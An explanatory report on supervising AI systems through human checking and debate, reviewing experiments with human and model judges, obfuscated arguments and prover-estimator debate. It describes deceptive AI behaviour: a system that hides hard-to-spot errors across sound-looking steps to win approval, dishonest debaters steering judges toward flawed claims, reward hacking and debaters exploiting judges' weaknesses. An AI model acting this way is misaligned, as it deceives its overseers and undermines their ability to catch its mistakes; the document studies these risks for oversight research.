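Students using any of the three interactive displays did significantly better than those reading ordinary text. Their gain in locating errors is more convincing than their gain in judging whether solutions were correct. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all without reading would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group did. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how often people reject sound work, the error that builds up fastest in long arguments. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, locating errors and time taken, so at least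 some of the published statistics are probably wrong.

The displays also highlighted the numbers in colour and summarised the problem, and either feature could explain some of the improvement. More importantly, students could see the whole problem throughout and go back to earlier steps. The result therefore supports laying out steps clearly for people, but it doesn't support hiding the rest of the work from them.

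Other studies give reasons to be cautious about hiding the wider context from people checking AI answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checked answers against a document faster when they had selected passages or an AI-written explanation than when they had only the full document, and they remained highly confident. But the explanations made them worse at noticing wrong answers. The researchers suggest that selected passages suit simple checks, while the full document may lead to more accurate judgments on complex ones.

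People may also find it harder to judge a step than to judge the result. In *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looked for serious failures in written instructions for everyday tasks. They agreed less about where the first failure was than about whether there was one. Their agreement on location was 0.307, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore used a single verdict on each set of instructions.

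*DeepFact* (2026) concluded that even experts were unreliable at checking individual claims from AI-written research reports. The researchers hid claims with known answers among those that specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked. Some of the hidden claims contained planted errors, such as conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

AI systems might do some of the checking themselves. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model that checked 21 research-level proofs step by step found subtle errors that models judging whole proofs had missed. It had trouble with proofs that presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous form, and it failed to verify three of the valid proofs. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a proof, unlike a business plan or a film review, is supposed to state everything that each step depends on.

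Any of these methods also has to work better than simply letting a person question the AI system about its answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people given extra help with judging answers did no better overall. According to the paper, no published method was known to have helped human judges more than open conversation with a modern model.

In several of these tests, researchers chose or planted the errors. An AI system that has learned to get its work approved might make errors that people tend to miss and spread them across steps that each look sound. This is one reason some researchers want a second AI system to argue against the first.

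## Supervising AI by having two sides argue before a human judge

The bank that received the 2,000-page plan for 50 cafés could ask a second AI system to read it and argue that the plan is wrong. In debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge only has to look at the points they disagree about.

In four experiments since 2023, human judges who followed a debate were right more often than those who heard a single adviser, although the difference in the most recent experiment could be due to chance. Debate didn't help in two earlier experiments, where judges could read some of the text themselves. All six experiments used fairly short arguments. In longer ones, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a mistake that even an expert opponent can't find.

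### How a debate follows one branch

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a system each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and the system learns by trying to win. The two copies may give the same answer, so unlike a devil's advocate, neither has to defend something it believes is false. Irving and colleagues hope the system will learn to be honest, because they think it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

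Suppose the main argument of the café plan looks like this:

- The 50 cafés will make a profit of $1 million a year.
  - They will take $12 million.
    - Each café will take $200,000 during the day.
    - Each café will take $40,000 in the evening.
  - They will cost $11 million.
    - Rent will be $3 million.
    - Wages will be $5 million.
    - Supplies will be $3 million.

The opponent says that the takings are too high because the evening sales are wrong, and quotes a page that lists every café as closing at 6 p.m. Without evening sales, the cafés take $10 million and lose $1 million. The judge settles the question by comparing two pages, without having to look at the costs. People checking one page each would have missed this mistake.

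Debate is a kind of decomposition in which an opponent chooses the part that the judge examines. If a plan had ten parts, each with ten smaller parts, and each of those rested on ten claims, there would be 1,000 claims in all, but a judge following one branch would check only one. A single flaw defeats the plan if its conclusion needs every part. When an argument instead combines several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a piece only for being overstated.

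Having the judge check only one step seems to solve the problem of errors building up over many steps. However, the judge's worst mistakes then matter more than the average error rate, because an opponent trying to win will pick the sound step that looks most wrong. If just one step in a long argument would mislead the judge, a dishonest opponent who knows the judge well could win every time, unless the other side can explain the step.

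Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. The debater gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the opponent says which count is wrong. They then split the disputed half in the same way, and after at most 30 rounds the judge has a single number to check. More generally, with perfect players, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

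The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used programs instead of people. The judge, a program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge picked the true digit 88.9% of the time.

### Arguments that didn't help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this method with human judges. They hired 14 experienced writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for the right or wrong answer to a question, with quotations as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. The workers could always look at the story, and for some questions they also saw the quotations,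 either alone or with the arguments.

Accuracy was 63 to 70% with only the story, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It was 72 to 74% with quotations and 68 to 72% with quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but adding arguments didn't raise accuracy further. The workers didn't rate their confidence. In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

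The writers in this experiment didn't respond to each other, which is a large part of debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals, which wasn't a significant difference.

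These judges did state their confidence and could decline to answer. When declining brought little advantage, judges who saw arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. This pattern mostly disappeared after the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) wrote that the team remained "broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task".

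### Judges who can't see the text

In the next experiment, the judges could not read the story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were students from New York University's debating team, and six were researchers on the study. Debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, who had also read the story but had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

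Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to draw out the key evidence, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't add the single adviser until June. By then, the mix of participants had changed. The significance test also treats the sessions as independent, although the same few people took part in many of them.

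In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a gap of the same size with AI debaters. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, and selected the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each statement. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their answers. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy.

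Both experiments measured judges' confidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points after debates and 17 after sessions with a single adviser, but judges who were at least 90% sure were overconfident in both settings. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges of debates were somewhat underconfident. When they had read only the debate, they were at least 75% sure on 65% of questions, and 94% of those answers were right. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone with time to read the text.

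An adviser who is wrong half the time is a deliberately harsh comparison. Someone who always believed an adviser that was right 95% of the time would get 95% of the answers right, more than any group of judges in these experiments. The results therefore support using debate to guard against a system that might be lying, but they don't show that debate improves on a system that is nearly always right.

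### What changed between the failures and the successes

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the text | Debaters | Accuracy in the comparison group | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 | 90 seconds | Hired writers | About 73% (quotations) | About 71% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 16 | 5 minutes | Hired writers | 75% (quotations) | 72% |
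| Michael and colleagues | 19 people in both roles | None | Students and researchers | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | From the same group | None | GPT-4 | 80% (single adviser) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | None | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 attempts | 78% (single adviser) | 88% |

Hiding the text probably made the biggest difference, because judges who couldn't read the story had almost no information except what the debaters gave them, so they had more to gain from the debate. Those who could read it were right about two-thirds of the time without any help, and they could use the quotations to find the relevant passages.

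The later experiments also used a baseline that was easier to beat. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone. The later experiments mainly compared debate with a single adviser, so they don't show how well judges would have done with both sides' quotations and no arguments. Since quotations were what helped in 2022, they could account for much of the later gains too.

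Genuine quotations may be necessary for debate to work. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story and the judge would have no way to tell. But judges in the failed experiments also had genuine quotations, so the quotations can't explain why the later experiments succeeded. The later debates were also longer, usually two or three rounds, but adding rebuttals hadn't helped in 2022.

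The debaters' skill seems to matter when the text is hidden. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater under the same rules, and debate did no better than a single adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and seldom answered its opponent's points. The human debaters could also have done better, since in 46% of the mistakes in their debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence.

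When Khan and colleagues used language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result for models trained to win debates. Judges were also more accurate with these models than with two advisers trained to argue separately for opposite answers. This held even when each side made only one statement and couldn't reply, so training against an opponent seems to produce more useful arguments.

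### Claims that people already have opinions about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a topic on which judges may already have strong views, unlike an unfamiliar science fiction story. One claim was about whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources.

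| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate. Most of its advantage over a single adviser came from the mainstream judges, whom the adviser made less accurate. When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser wasn't significant.

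Judges were right 70% of the time after a debate, but their stated confidence was barely more useful than always saying 50%. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. After sessions with a single adviser, judges scored 0.335. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about ten scientific and technical developments, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. The debaters were copies of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and argued from their own knowledge. The judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

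Among 92 people who each read one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement. The two final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance with groups of this size.

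The changes of mind are more encouraging. After a debate, 19 of the 23 people who switched answers chose the right one. After talking to a single adviser, only 16 of 34 did. More than half of the debate group started with the wrong answer, so random switching would also have improved accuracy, but probably not by this much.

People's confidence rose from 58% to 68% with debate and from 57% to 73% with a single adviser, but the adviser did not make them more accurate. Gaining confidence without accuracy is a serious risk for anyone who supervises an AI system by asking it to explain itself, though the adviser in this experiment was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

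Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of three judges who had seen the same debate. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate in small groups, but this didn't make them more accurate. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. A bank that used debate would probably do better to have its employees vote separately than to hold a meeting.

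### Language models as judges

Training an AI system may take far more debates than people have time to judge, so developers would like models to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues describe an early test from 2024, in which Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

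Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have given mixed results too. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't quite significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a way to score answers during training. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

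Carro and colleagues also mention two experiments from 2026 that used debate in training. In one, debate reduced reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. In the other, debate improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

The prime-counting example works only if the opponent knows which half of the range contains the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people in all the roles and found that not knowing where the mistake is can be a serious problem. They blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, cross-examination could stop a debater from using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal mistake that is very hard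 to locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two tasks, testing whether a number is prime and finding its factors. Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes, but a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false.

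The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, which means one of the claims must be false. But it would have to find the factor to identify which one, and no publicly known method does that quickly. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right range. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is either.

In this case the opponent could ask the judge to run the quick test, but many questions have no such test. The judge also can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere" as a refutation, because a dishonest opponent could say that about any long argument, including a correct one.

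The experiments with human judges provide little evidence about how serious this problem is. A debater who has read a 5,000-word story can usually find the passage that exposes a lie, but a dishonest debater has many more places to hide one in a 2,000-page business plan or a research project with thousands of uncertain steps.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into parts as before. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to say which part is false. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

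In the example with 1,000 ranges, an honest estimator could give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Together, these probabilities imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to undermine the argument. To defend the argument, the prover must show that one of the probabilities is badly wrong. The estimates for the 999 true claims are each off by only 0.1 percentage points. Only the estimate for the false claim is badly wrong, but the prover doesn't know which claim is false, and pointing it out would expose the prover's own lie.

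Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules without much more computing power than its opponent. But the proof assumes the honest debater has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change if the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong.

The example shows why they need this assumption. Suppose an honest prover has a valid argument with 1,000 necessary steps. A dishonest estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true, which again implies about one mistake. Every estimate is almost right, so the prover has no large error to point to, and a correct argument fails. Arguments with several independent reasons are safer, but it isn't clear how many important questions have arguments like that.

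The judge also has to be right about the small claims at the end of the debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest using a varied jury to reduce the risk. But if a false claim sounds right to every juror, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards it.
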